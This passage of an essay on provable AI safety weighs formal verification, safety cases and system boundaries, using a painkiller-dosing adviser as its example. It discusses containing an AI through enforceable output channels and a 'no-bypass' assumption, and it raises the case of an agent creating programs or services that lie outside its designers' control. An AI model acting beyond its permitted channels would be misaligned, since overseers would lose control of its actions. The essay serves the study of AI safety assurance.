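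Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that accurate world models must be possible, because an AI that can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity must be able to predict the world well. But a safety proof has to cover every possible route to harm, while a dangerous plan needs only one that works. An AI's ability to predict people would also not give engineers a model they could read and check.

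Some of the disagreement is about what people want to prove. A reply to Dickson's article objects that it attacks a stronger claim than its opponents made. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless might require a simulated human body, but the opponents had proposed machines that provably can't produce certain listed pathogens. Steve Omohundro, who signed *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, wrote in the same LessWrong discussion that engineers should design systems whose safety can be proved, and that his aim was to protect infrastructure such as cryptographic keys and computer hardware against AI attacks. The dose filter's guarantee is similarly narrow. It is achievable and worth having, but it doesn't establish that the advice is safe.

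Omohundro also reported that experts expected AI to prove theorems as well as people with PhDs by 2026, and the recent proofs about Signal show that they were right. Dickson had accepted that AI would help with proofs, but argued that the models and specifications would be harder. That argument has held up better than the scepticism about formal verification as a whole. Proofs about software now cover far more than they did in 2024, but getting evidence that people follow dosage advice still requires asking them.

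Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, goes further than Dickson and argues that attempts to specify correct behaviour face fundamental limits as well as practical ones. For example, Young argues that having a system check the meaning of its own behaviour is NP-complete even in simplified forms, meaning no known method solves every case quickly. This alone doesn't rule out useful proofs, because chip designers routinely solve large instances of NP-complete problems.

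Even with a perfect model, Dickson notes, a buyer still has to know that the machine they receive is the one the proof describes. Inspectors could in principle take a car apart to check, but someone who uses an adviser over the internet can't tell whether the verified system is the one answering. Dickson concludes that such guarantees require continuous physical inspection. The system's identity is therefore another assumption the user makes about the environment, and the company that runs the service has to provide evidence for it.

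### Where the system ends

The five steps assume that the designers know which parts belong to the AI system and which to its surroundings. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, argues that for a highly capable AI, drawing this boundary and other standard steps of safety engineering raise unsolved scientific problems in agent foundations, the theory of what an agent is and how it relates to the world it acts in.

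Long's subject is the safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers begin a safety case by drawing a system boundary. They usually put the parts that the designer controls inside it and treat everything else as the environment. If they draw it too tightly, some of the risks they are responsible for go unaddressed, and if they draw it too widely, they have to answer for risks they can't control. They then state the conditions in which the system is meant to operate, usually considering only its intended use.

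This is manageable for the car. The brakes, sensors and software are inside the boundary, other drivers are outside it, and the operating conditions are certain roads, speeds and kinds of weather. The boundary doesn't change while the car drives.

The boundary is harder to draw for the painkiller adviser. Its users are outside the boundary because the designers don't control them, yet the adviser's purpose is to change what they do. If the designers then let it write programs and give tasks to other AI agents, it could set up a reminder service on a user's phone, where the designers have no access. A boundary drawn on the first day would leave out that service, but one that included everything the adviser might create would make the designers responsible for machines they have never seen. *Embedded Agency as a Lens on LLM Systems* describes the underlying difficulty that such an agent is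 part of the environment it reasons about. The paper also expresses doubt that strong assurances are possible for systems that nobody designed to be verifiable.

Contracts partly avoid this problem because they don't require a theory of what the agent is. The designers can draw the boundary at the channels they can enforce, as Ciliberto and colleagues do with the Airlock, and count everything beyond it as environment, including programs the AI has written. The no-bypass assumption then splits into two claims. The first is that the AI can act only through the listed channels, a claim that inspectors and hired attackers can test. The second is that whatever passes through those channels causes harm only in ways the model includes.

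How much the second claim leaves open depends on what the channels can carry. The follower's channels carry commands to accelerate and brake, and engineers have decades of accident records showing how those can hurt people. The adviser's channel carries text, which can contain a program, a rumour or a persuasive argument. The adviser's designers could restrict it to six replies: five doses and "Ask a pharmacist". A pharmacist could then review every reply before the service launched and consider what people might do with it. But the adviser could no longer answer most of people's questions, and some people would take those questions to an unrestricted chatbot.
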